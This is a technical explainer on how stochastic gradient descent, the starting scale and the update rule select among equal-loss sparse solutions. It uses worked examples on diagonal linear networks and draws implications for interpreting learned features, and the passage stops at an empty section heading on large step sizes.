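# How stochastic gradient descent selects among sparse solutions, and what this means for claims about learned features

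## Many solutions with the same loss

Engineers train almost all neural networks with some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them gradually until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. For a network that predicts quantities, it is often the average squared error.

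The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats. Each update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is all the weights and the step size η (also called the learning rate) sets how far they move. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses every training example at every step. SGD uses a random subset, called a mini-batch, of B examples, where B is the batch size. This takes less computation per step but is noisy, because different mini-batches give somewhat different directions. Large steps and small batches both make the path more erratic. In the analysis in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023), the effect of step size and batch size depends on their ratio, η/B.

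Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights can bring the loss to zero. Most of these settings would do badly on new data, but gradient methods tend to reach ones that do well, even when the objective doesn't penalise complexity (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). A training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss is called its implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. Researchers disagree about what produces this bias and about when it favours sparse solutions, which use few parts of the model.

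### Two coefficients and one data point

Even a model with two weights can have many solutions with the same loss. Suppose the model computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the training data is a single example with input x = (1, 2) and target 2. The loss is (b₁ + 2b₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever b₁ + 2b₂ = 2. This equation describes a line in the plane of the two weights, and every point on the line fits the data perfectly.

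If gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the initial output is 0 and the error is −2. The gradient is twice the error times the input, or (−4, −8). The first three steps lead to (0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7). The error halves with each step, and the coefficients approach (0.4, 0.8). Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the path stays on the ray from the origin through (1, 2), which meets the line of solutions only at (0.4, 0.8).

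The meeting point is also the solution closest to the origin in ordinary distance. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument for linear models with squared error and similar losses. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution nearest its starting point. Step size and batch size don't change the end point, because mini-batch gradients are combinations of the same inputs. The end point does depend on where training starts. From (−0.5, 0), the same procedure ends at (0, 1).

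The solution (0.4, 0.8) uses both coefficients, and their absolute values add up to 1.2. Statisticians looking for a sparse solution often minimise this sum, called the ℓ1 norm. On this line, (0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is 1. But (2, 0) also has only one non-zero coefficient, so there may be no single "sparsest solution" if we only count non-zero coefficients. Minimising the ℓ1 norm breaks the tie, but the result depends on the units of the inputs. If someone recorded the second input on a different scale, so that the data point was (1, 0.5), the solution (2, 0) would have the smallest ℓ1 norm.

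A different update rule can lead to a different solution from the same starting point. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. Here that is always b₂, so it goes straight from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Martens and colleagues, 2025) argues that in neural networks, too, the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. These differences matter when the model is given new data. For the input (1, 0), the solutions (0.4, 0.8), (0, 1) and (2, 0) predict 0.4, 0 and 2. All three have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which prediction is right.

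### Weights, function and representation

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) observes that people often compare networks but rarely define a "solution". A workable definition, from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), is any setting of the weights whose loss is below a small threshold. Each setting determines both the function the network computes, meaning its output for every possible input, and its internal representation, meaning the activity of its hidden units. Many settings can give the same function, and their representations can differ.

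Two networks can compute the same function, such as 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂, with different hidden activity. In one two-layer network, the first layer copies the inputs into two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the second layer computes 0.4h₁ + 0.8h₂. If we multiply the weights into the first hidden unit by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10, and do the reverse for the second unit, the hidden units become 10x₁ and 0.1x₂ and the outgoing weights become 0.04 and 8. The output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activity on the training example changes from (1, 2) to (10, 0.2), so the first unit is now more active than the second.

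Hidden units can be mixed as well as rescaled. Let the hidden units be x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with outgoing weights 0.6 and −0.2. The output is still 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂. A researcher who examined the first network would report that its hidden units represent the two inputs, but the units in this network represent the inputs' sum and difference. In general, applying any invertible matrix Q to the first layer of a two-layer linear network and its inverse to the second leaves the output unchanged (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025, *Not all solutions are created equal*).

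Networks in practical use are not linear, which removes some of this freedom. A common hidden unit is the ReLU, which outputs its summed input when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Rescaling ReLU units by a positive factor or reordering them still leaves the network's output exactly unchanged, but mixing them in general does not. Rescaling doesn't change which inputs activate a unit, so a claim about those inputs remains true, but it can invalidate claims based on the size of the activation. Other exact changes are more troublesome. For example, one can add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. The unit will respond to some inputs, perhaps in a pattern that looks meaningful, but contribute nothing to the network's output.

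Braun and his co-authors trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, plotted as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The edit didn't change the predicted digit for any training image, though it did change the network's exact outputs. They also showed that edits that preserve the exact outputs can still obscure the task's structure in the hidden layer.

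Test error cannot distinguish between these representations either, because networks with the same outputs have the same test error. Small changes to the weights can distinguish between them. In the example above, raising the weight from x₂ into the second hidden unit by 0.1 changes the original network's output on the training input by 0.16 and the rescaled network's by 1.6. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least sensitive to random noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activities, which the training data determine. Their proof does not establish whether training reaches those solutions.

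Selection can happen at each of these levels. For weights, consider a network with quadratic hidden units trained to reproduce the outputs of another such network. The weights that do this perfectly form a continuous surface, and according to *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), SGD ends at the point on it nearest the starting weights, although every point computes the same function. At the level of functions, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series the optimiser determines which near-optimal function is learned, even where test losses are statistically indistinguishable. For representations, Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, consider pairs of deep linear networks trained on different views of the same data. Almost all of the lowest-loss solutions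 give the two networks mismatched hidden layers, but in the solutions they derive for SGD, the hidden layers match up to rotation and scale. Their proof replaces SGD with a modified loss that approximates it, so the result applies to that approximation.

### Senses of "sparse"

Authors use the word for at least five properties, which differ in what they count.

- Coefficients: most coefficients of a linear model are zero, as in (0, 1).
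- Input weights, or connections: most of the possible connections into a unit are missing. A unit in an image classifier that reads a dozen pixels is sparse in this sense. *Sparse learning enabled by constraints on connectivity and function* (2024) studies a model neuron that has to learn a set of associations with only a fixed fraction of its connections present.
- Activations: any one input switches on few hidden features, though each feature may be in use for some input or other. This is what Andriushchenko and colleagues mean by sparse features in deep networks.
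- Neurons: a wide network contains few distinct units. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, show a network of 1,000 hidden units whose input weights line up along a handful of directions during training, so that a far smaller network could compute the same function.
- Dictionary entries: a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on a network's activations, rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The sparsity here belongs to the description, and the activations themselves may be dense.

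None of these implies the others. For example, a thousand units that point in only four directions amount to four distinct units, even if none of their weights is zero. According to Liang and colleagues, a simple function made of a few flat pieces can arise in two ways. The input weights can align during training, or they can hardly move while sparse output weights select a few of them. The paper counts only the first as feature learning and calls the second feature selection. Its experiment also uses weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, so some of the sparsity may not come from implicit bias.

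### Two readings of solution-space collapse

"Solution-space collapse" has no settled technical definition. It can mean that many solutions still exist but the training dynamics confine the network to a small region of them, or that the task and data rule out most candidates, leaving few solutions.

The two-coefficient example illustrates both. The line of solutions is infinitely long, but the dynamics of gradient descent bring every run that starts within 0.1 of the origin to within 0.1 of (0.4, 0.8). Adding a second training example, with input (0, 1) and target 1, forces b₂ = 1 and therefore b₁ = 0, which shrinks the line to the single point (0, 1) whatever the algorithm. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* states the general rule that weights fit a combined dataset perfectly if and only if they fit each of its parts perfectly, so an added example can only shrink the set of solutions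 or leave it unchanged.

If fifty trained networks turn out alike, the data may allow only one kind of solution, or training may favour one kind among many. Changing the starting point or optimiser while keeping the data fixed helps distinguish these cases, because it can lead to a different solution only if one exists. The answer also depends on which properties of the networks are compared. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained sets of fifty recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step over time, on tasks of varying difficulty. Harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar but their weights less similar.

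Neural collapse and model collapse are unrelated, despite their similar names. Neural collapse is a geometric pattern within a single network. Late in the training of a classifier, the last-layer activations of all examples of a class shrink towards the average for that class. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on the output of models. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) analyses the extreme case, in which a model is repeatedly fitted to data that it generated entirely by itself. Stochastic collapse is a different process from both, and the physicist Surya Ganguli distinguished it from other types of collapse when he presented it in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*.

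### The rival explanations

One explanation for which solution training finds is the starting point and the update rule. Together they fully determine the solution in the two-coefficient example, and they can favour sparse coefficients in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient is built from products of trained weights. Another explanation is mini-batch noise, which on this view shrinks whatever the network does not need to fit the data. A third is that training collapses onto smaller subnetworks. In the best-developed version, stochastic collapse, gradient noise pulls neurons into a state where they are zero or identical, and SGD does not leave that state. Other explanations are based on the shape of the loss surface, and predict that training will settle in wide, flat regions because it passes over or falls out of narrow ones. The last explanation is that the choice of optimiser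 matters little, because a demanding task and enough data leave few solutions and any competent training procedure will find one of them.

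## The view that the starting point and update rule select

On this view, selection needs no randomness, because full-batch training is deterministic and the data, starting weights and update rule fix where it ends. The view also claims that one can often work out in advance which quantity the end point minimises, and that for some choices of starting weights and update rule this quantity is a measure of sparsity. In the plain linear model of the last section, gradient descent from zero reached (0.4, 0.8), which uses both coefficients. If the coefficients are instead products of weights, gradient descent can end almost exactly at the sparse solution (0, 1), depending on the size of the starting weights.

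### Gradient flow on a diagonal linear network

In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient is a difference of two squares, bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts the weights u and v instead of b directly. The network is called diagonal because each hidden unit connects to a single input. It can compute the same functions as the plain linear model. If every weight starts at the same positive number α, the squares cancel, so both coefficients start at zero whatever α is.

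Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where training then leads. They used gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent in which the steps become vanishingly small and the weights follow a smooth path. Take one training example with input x, and let r be the model's output minus the target. With loss r², the weights obey

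duᵢ/dt = −4r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 4r xᵢvᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If s stands for −8 times the error r accumulated over training, then uᵢ = α·exp(s xᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α·exp(−s xᵢ/2). Squaring and subtracting gives

bᵢ = α²(exp(s xᵢ) − exp(−s xᵢ)) = 2α²·sinh(s xᵢ).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is roughly linear near zero and roughly exponential further out. With several training examples, a weighted sum of the training inputs replaces s x in the formula.

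In the running example, x = (1, 2) and the target is 2, so b₁ = 2α²·sinh(s) and b₂ = 2α²·sinh(2s). Training stops when b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, which fixes s. Solving for different starting scales gives these end points:

| Starting scale α | b₁ | b₂ | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

The pattern arises because the second input is twice as large, so u₂ grows at twice the exponential rate of u₁. Starting from 0.01, u₂ has to grow about a hundredfold to bring b₂ close to 1. In the same time u₁ grows only tenfold, to 0.1, which leaves b₁ at 0.01. Starting from 1, u₂ grows by only 22% and u₁ by 10% before the loss reaches zero. Exponential growth this small is nearly linear, so the coefficients stay nearly proportional to the inputs, as they do in the plain model.

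### The quantity that training minimises

Woodworth and colleagues then asked which function Q(b) is smallest at the end point, compared with all other solutions. At the lowest point of a convex Q on the line of solutions, the slopes of Q must be a multiple of the input (1, 2), since otherwise a small move along the line would lower Q further. Inverting the sinh formula gives arcsinh(bᵢ/2α²) = s xᵢ, which is a multiple of the input. A function with slopes arcsinh(bᵢ/2α²) therefore meets the condition, and integrating the slopes gives

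Q(b) = α² Σ q(bᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The argument works for any number of training examples, but it assumes that training reaches zero loss.

The slope is the rate at which Q increases as a coefficient gets larger. When α is 1, the slope is 0.05 for a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.48 for a coefficient of 1. It rises almost in proportion to the coefficient's size, as it does for a sum of squares, so Q is lower when the solution uses several smaller coefficients instead of one large one. When α is 0.01, the slopes are 6.9 and 9.2, so a coefficient ten times as large has a slope only a third higher. The ℓ1 norm has the same slope for non-zero coefficients of any size, and Q gets closer to this as α shrinks. A large α therefore gives the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length of the vector of coefficients), and a small α gives the one with the smallest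 ℓ1 norm.

As α shrinks, the penalty for each extra unit of a coefficient becomes constant only slowly, because it depends on α through a logarithm. In the running example, the unwanted coefficient b₁ is only about as large as α because one input is twice the size of the other. If the inputs were 1.8 and 2, the sparse solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm would still be (0, 1), but α = 0.01 would lead to about (0.30, 0.73), and b₁ would not fall to 0.01 until α was about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems need an exponentially small α to come close to the ℓ1 solution, whereas a moderately large α is enough for the ℓ2 solution.

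The plain linear model ends at the solution whose weights are nearest to where it started, but the diagonal network matches this rule only when α is very large or very small. As α shrinks, the nearest-weights solution approaches the ℓ1 solution much faster than the network's actual solution does. In a diagonal network with D layers, where bᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ, explicitly penalizing the squared weights amounts to penalizing Σ|bᵢ|^(2/D), which for three or more layers favours sparse coefficients even more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. Gradient flow from a tiny start still leads to the ℓ1 solution at every depth. How small α must be depends on the depth, and with three or more layers it need only be polynomially small.

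The relative sizes of the starting weights matter less as their overall scale shrinks. If the weights start at different values, all scaled by α, then a large α leads to a weighted ℓ2 norm that penalizes weights less if they started larger. As α goes to zero, these differences disappear and the limit is the plain ℓ1 norm, so two researchers who started from different, very small values would find the same sparse coefficients.

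The solutions at the two ends can differ greatly in how well they predict new data. Woodworth and colleagues consider data with d random inputs, of which only r affect the target. The ℓ1 solution predicts well once the number of examples is of order r·log d. The ℓ2 solution fits the same training data perfectly, but predicts new data well only once the number of examples is of order d.

### Lazy and rich training

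These two ends illustrate a distinction that applies to neural networks generally. In "lazy" training, also known as the kernel regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. The "features" in this theory are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, such as 2uᵢxᵢ for the weight uᵢ. In lazy training these slopes hardly change, so the network does little more than fit a linear model to the features it started with. With α = 10 in the example, no weight changes by more than about 0.2%. In "rich" training, the features change. With α = 0.01, the slope for u₂ grows a hundredfold and the slope for u₁ tenfold.

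Woodworth and colleagues credit Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors with observing that scale controls entry into the lazy regime, and a 2017 paper by Gunasekar and co-authors with the ℓ1 limit. They contribute the exact formula for the cases between the lazy regime and the ℓ1 limit.

Width matters as well as scale. One experiment used full-batch gradient descent, with a very small step size and random starting weights of typical size α, to train a product of two matrices whose inner dimension k is the network's width. The task was to fill in a 10 × 10 table from 60 of its entries. The true table had rank one, meaning every row was a multiple of the same row. When α²k was well below 1, training recovered the true table. When it was well above 1, the unseen entries kept their starting values. A wide network can therefore train lazily even if each of its weights starts small.

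They also varied the starting scale in ordinary networks. A network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units reached 100% training accuracy on the MNIST digits at every scale they tried. Its test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard starting weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer frozen at its random values, gave 2.7%, so training the hidden layer helped little when the starting weights were large. This supports the distinction between lazy and rich training, but it is weaker evidence about sparsity, because test error does not measure how many hidden units a network uses. The MNIST runs also used mini-batches, so they do not separate the effect of the starting point from that of mini-batch noise.

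### Deeper networks and finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, which gradient flow leaves out. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis to gradient descent with finite steps and any number of layers. They prove that training converges if the steps are small enough, and that the end point minimises the same kind of quantity as before, but with a shifted starting point in place of the actual one. The shift depends on the step size and on the whole path of training. Their bound on the shift is proportional to the largest step, so the shift vanishes in the limit of gradient flow. An earlier proof for deep diagonal networks relied on exponentially small steps.

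In the two-coefficient example, with α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent ends at about (0.012, 0.994), whereas gradient flow ends at (0.010, 0.995). Finite steps have the same effect as reducing the starting weight of each growing coefficient, and the reduction is larger where the gradients were larger. Here the reduction is slightly larger for b₂, so the solution is a little less sparse. A rule for the end point still exists, but it depends on the path taken during training, so nobody can evaluate it exactly without running the training.

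### Changing the update rule

The sinh formula depends on weights that change in proportion to their own size, which is a property of the update rule as much as of the network. From the equations for u and v, the coefficient itself moves at the rate

dbᵢ/dt = −4√(bᵢ² + 4α⁴)·gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to bᵢ. Training u and v by gradient flow is therefore the same as training b directly with a rule that multiplies each slope by √(bᵢ² + 4α⁴), apart from a constant. Mathematicians call rules of this type mirror descent. When α is small, the multiplier is close to |bᵢ|, so large coefficients move quickly and coefficients near zero barely move. The starting scale of the diagonal network has become a constant in the update rule for b.

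Other update rules can select different solutions. Adam, whose variants train most transformers (the architecture behind current language models), divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. On the plain linear model, sign descent from (0, 0) moves along the diagonal and, with small steps, ends at (0.67, 0.67). This solution has the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the coefficients. It is not sparse, since both coefficients are nonzero and equal.

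The diagonal network does not produce a sparse solution under sign descent either. At each step, u₁ and u₂ grow by the same amount, however small they are, and v₁ and v₂ shrink by the same amount. The two coefficients therefore stay equal and again end at about (0.67, 0.67) whether the starting scale α is 1 or 0.01, whereas under gradient flow α determined which solution was reached.

In *HORST*, Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026) tested the update rules on a larger problem. They drew 80 examples with 100 random inputs each and labelled every example +1 or −1 by a rule that used only the first two inputs. Infinitely many linear classifiers label all 80 correctly. On such data, the loss they used keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. Theory predicts the direction that separates the two classes with the smallest norm, where the norm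 depends on the update rule: ℓ2 for gradient descent, ℓ∞ for sign descent and ℓ1 for multiplicative updates.

They ran each optimiser for 10,000 steps on three random datasets. SGD put slightly more weight on the two relevant inputs but spread a good deal over the other 98. Adam gave nearly all 100 inputs weights of almost the same size. When they instead multiplied each weight by a factor that depended on the SGD or Adam step, the weights stayed near zero for all but the two relevant inputs. When they trained a diagonal network on the same type of problem, gradient descent found the relevant inputs, but Adam overfitted.

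All runs in the 100-input comparison used the full dataset at every step, so the optimiser labelled "SGD" was plain gradient descent, and mini-batch noise cannot explain the differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the update rule alone can select between sparse and dense solutions. However, it used only three datasets, and its fixed number of steps favours some rules, because gradient descent slows down as the loss falls and sign descent does not. The design also suits an ℓ1 preference, since the label depends on two individual inputs. If the label had depended on two random mixtures of all 100 inputs, the correct classifier would have had no zero weights.

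A theorem about SGD therefore does not carry over unchanged to a model trained with an Adam-type optimiser, even if the architecture, data and starting weights are the same. There is not yet a complete replacement for such a theorem. Jacobs and colleagues prove that a multiplicative update can override the bias of a whole family of rules and lead to the ℓ1 solution, but sign descent is the limiting case of that family, and they describe that case as open. Adam also only approximates sign descent, because it averages gradients over many steps. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether changing the optimiser also changes the features of deep networks.

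### How far the results reach

Diagonal networks are linear in their inputs, and each hidden unit receives only one input. Training can change how strongly a unit responds to that input, but it cannot make the unit respond to a different one. The theory therefore explains how training selects among existing features, but interpretability researchers usually want to know how a network forms its features.

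Some evidence comes from non-linear networks. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units to fit a few points on a graph. When the initial weights were small, the network learned straight lines between neighbouring points, whatever the relative scale of the two layers. When the initial weights were large, it learned smooth curves whose shape depended on that relative scale. The straight-line solution resembles a sparse one because the function bends in only a few places.

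*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) extends the theory of update rules to a broad class of non-linear classifiers, including ReLU networks without bias terms. Jacobs and Montúfar show that the direction of mirror flow, the continuous version of mirror descent, approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm, where the update rule determines the norm. This solution may not have the smallest norm, because many solutions can satisfy those conditions in a non-linear network. They also trained networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. The network trained with an ℓ1 preference concentrated its weight on a few neurons that pointed in the teacher's directions. The network trained with an ℓ3 preference also learned the teacher's directions, but used all of its active neurons. Both networks learned features,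 so rich training does not always produce a sparse network. The choice of rule affected how many neurons carried the same information, which matters to anyone who interprets neurons one at a time.

These results support the role of the update rule more than that of the starting point. They concern rules that few engineers use, and they do not establish that ordinary gradient descent from a small start gives sparse neurons in a deep network. Jacobs and Montúfar also find that training can take exponentially long to approach its limiting direction, so a network trained for a realistic time may be far from the solution the theorem describes.

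Small starting weights raise a similar difficulty. If all the weights in a diagonal network are exactly zero, the gradient is zero and training never begins, so training leaves a start close to zero slowly. In the two-coefficient example, u₂ initially grows at a rate of 16u₂ and takes about ln(1/α)/16 to reach a size near 1. Reducing α from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰ makes this time five times as long, which is tolerable. With three layers, the early growth rate is proportional to u₂², and the time is proportional to 1/α. A deeper network can reach the same sparsity from a larger start, but it takes longer to escape any given small start. For the general case, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut give an upper bound on the loss that worsens as the start approaches zero. They point out that this does not prove that training is slow, which would require a matching lower bound.

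In practice, engineers start training far from the sparse limit. In the network experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, the standard starting scale lay just outside the lazy regime, where test error was good and training was still easy. At that scale, the theory for diagonal networks predicts a compromise between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions. Lowering the effective starting scale during training would make the solution sparser. Mini-batch noise lowers it in diagonal networks, according to the analysis summarised and extended in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024).

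## The view that mini-batch noise selects

The lower effective starting scale in diagonal networks is one instance of a broader claim that mini-batch noise shrinks every part of a network that the data do not constrain, leaving the network sparse. Researchers have proved versions of this claim for simple linear networks. For deep non-linear networks, the claim rests on experiments and a conjecture.

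### A random force that depends on the weights

The gradient on a mini-batch equals the gradient on the full dataset plus an error that averages to zero over all possible mini-batches. The variance of this error is about Γ/B, where Γ is the average squared distance between the gradients of single examples and their mean. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so it adds random motion with variance η²Γ/B. The number of steps SGD needs to travel a given distance is proportional to 1/η, so the random motion that builds up over that distance has variance proportional to η/B.

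Many papers replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a continuous path with random jitter:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) · Σ(θ)^½ dW.

Here t is the step size times the number of steps, dW is a stream of tiny independent Gaussian pushes, and Σ(θ) is the covariance of the single-example gradients. By analogy with physics, researchers call η/B the temperature.

The covariance Σ(θ) depends on the weights. With squared error, an example's gradient is twice its error times the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The noise is therefore strong while errors are large, and it vanishes once the network fits every example. A weight that has no effect on the output receives no noise.

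In a diagonal network, the slope for the weight uᵢ is 2uᵢxᵢ, so the noise on uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself. This kind of noise shrinks weights. Suppose two training examples give the loss slopes of +1 and −1 with respect to the coefficient bᵢ. The average slope is zero, so full-batch gradient descent does not change uᵢ. SGD with one example per batch and a step size of 0.05 multiplies uᵢ by 0.9 and then by 1.1, which leaves 0.99uᵢ. The partner weight vᵢ goes up by 10% and then down by 10%, so it also ends 1% smaller. If fitting the data requires a large coefficient, the average gradient will push it back up. Otherwise, the shrinkage accumulates.

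### The modified loss

The 1% loss is the same whichever example comes first. It occurs only if the mini-batches differ, but their order doesn't have to be random. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derived a general formula for this kind of effect in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

Take two mini-batches with losses L₁ and L₂, gradients g₁ and g₂, and curvature matrices H₁ and H₂. SGD takes a step on one and then on the other, and the first step changes the gradient that the second one uses. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is

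−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂),

up to terms of order η³. Gradient flow on the average loss, run for the same time 2η, moves by

−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂).

The movement of SGD lacks the terms H₁g₁ and H₂g₂. Since 2Hg is the gradient of the squared length ‖g‖², the difference is a push of −(η²/4)∇(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which drives the weights towards places where the mini-batch gradients are small. With one example per batch, SGD on average follows gradient flow on the modified loss

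L(θ) + (η/4) · (mean squared length of the single-example gradients).

For larger batches and a large dataset, Smith and colleagues write the modified loss as L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B)Γ. Full-batch gradient descent also has the first penalty, but the second appears only with mini-batches, and its strength again depends on η/B.

The penalty can lead to sparsity in diagonal networks. For an example with loss r², it equals ηr² times the squared norm of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters, and that squared norm is 4Σxᵢ²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). If the errors stay roughly the same size for all inputs, the penalty averaged over the training data is roughly proportional to Σmᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), where mᵢ is the average of xᵢ². For a given coefficient bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the minimum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² is |bᵢ|. Minimising the penalty therefore means minimising Σmᵢ|bᵢ|, a weighted ℓ1 norm.

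However, all single-example gradients are zero at every solution that fits the data perfectly, so the penalty is also zero there and cannot rank those solutions. It can affect the weights only while errors remain, so how long they last matters a great deal.

The approximation is also limited to the average over mini-batch orderings, not a single run, and to training that uses each example once per pass through the data. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) instead follows consecutive steps and finds a further term, which favours weights where successive gradients point the same way. The formula of Smith and colleagues also fails near the largest stable step size, where the weights oscillate. Its most restrictive simplification is to drop third-order terms, which is safe only if the step size times the number of steps per pass is small. Smith and colleagues call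 this "an extreme approximation". In their main experiment, with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and the best step size of 2⁻⁶, the product is about 24.

The predictions nevertheless held up fairly well in that experiment, which used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a step size of 2⁻⁹, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss raised test accuracy. The best strength for the penalty was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best step size without the penalty.

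They also tested whether temperature explains the benefit. Their variant of SGD took n steps on each mini-batch, each 1/n the usual size, before moving to the next. In the limit of small steps, this variant and ordinary SGD follow the same SDE, so they should reach similar accuracy. Instead, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16. This suggests that, at least for that network, the SDE doesn't fully describe SGD and the finite size of the steps matters. But Smith and colleagues measured accuracy throughout, so their results don't show that the penalty makes deep networks sparse.

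### Noise and the starting scale

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a model in which sparsity can be derived. They replaced SGD with an SDE whose noise has the properties described above: it is proportional to each weight, and its variance is proportional to the loss. They proved that, with high probability, training converges to a perfect fit, and that this fit minimises the same quantity Q as under gradient flow. The only change is that a smaller effective starting scale replaces α. For input i it is

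αᵢ,∞ = α · exp(−2η mᵢ ∫₀^∞ L dt),

where L is a quarter of the mean squared error and each batch contains one example.

The integral is the total loss accumulated along the path. A run whose loss falls slowly accumulates more and ends at a sparser solution. The starting scale α matters through its logarithm, so α must shrink by a very large factor to make much difference, and the noise can shrink it that much. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the ratio α∞/α shrinks at least as fast as a power of α, so the noise reduces a smaller α by a larger factor.

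The factor mᵢ makes the shrinkage differ between coordinates. If 2η∫L dt is 0.5, the starting scale for an input with a mean square of 1 falls to 61% of α. Measuring the same input in units half as large raises its mean square to 4, and the starting scale then falls to 14% of α. When α is small, Q is approximately a weighted ℓ1 norm with weight ln(1/αᵢ,∞) on each coefficient, so the noise penalises the coefficients of large inputs more heavily. If those inputs are the relevant ones, the noise works partly against the sparse solution.

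In their experiment, Pesme and colleagues drew 40 examples, each with 100 random inputs of the same scale. Five of the inputs determined the target. They gave SGD and full-batch gradient descent the same step size, the largest that still allowed convergence. At initialization scales between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹, SGD ended closer to the true coefficients than gradient descent did, and its test loss was sometimes less than a tenth as large.

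A follow-up experiment tested the mechanism more directly. It started SGD at α = 0.01, recorded the loss, and used the formula to compute an effective starting scale for each coordinate. Full-batch gradient descent from those smaller values reached the same test loss as SGD had from 0.01. In this model, then, changing the starting point can reproduce the benefit of noise, so the explanations based on noise and on starting point are closely related.

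The theorem is about the SDE, not SGD itself, although simulated paths of the two looked very similar. It also requires small steps. The bound on η contains a factor of 1/400, while the experiments used the largest steps that still converged.

According to the formula, researchers can strengthen the effect by adding label noise, which means changing the targets at random at each step. In the exponent, L then becomes L plus the variance of the added noise (up to a constant), so the starting scale keeps falling even after the network fits the true targets. Too much label noise slows convergence or prevents it.

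Other kinds of added noise may not necessarily have this effect. The result of Pesme and colleagues depends on noise that lies along combinations of the training inputs, and noise of equal size in all directions lacks this property. Sander and colleagues tested whether such noise would mask the effect of mini-batch noise. They trained classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 72,000 steps, and added Gaussian noise that was larger than the mini-batch gradients. When the added noise was the same for all batch sizes, small batches still gave better test accuracy than large ones, but the experiment didn't measure sparsity.

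### When large steps help and when they hurt

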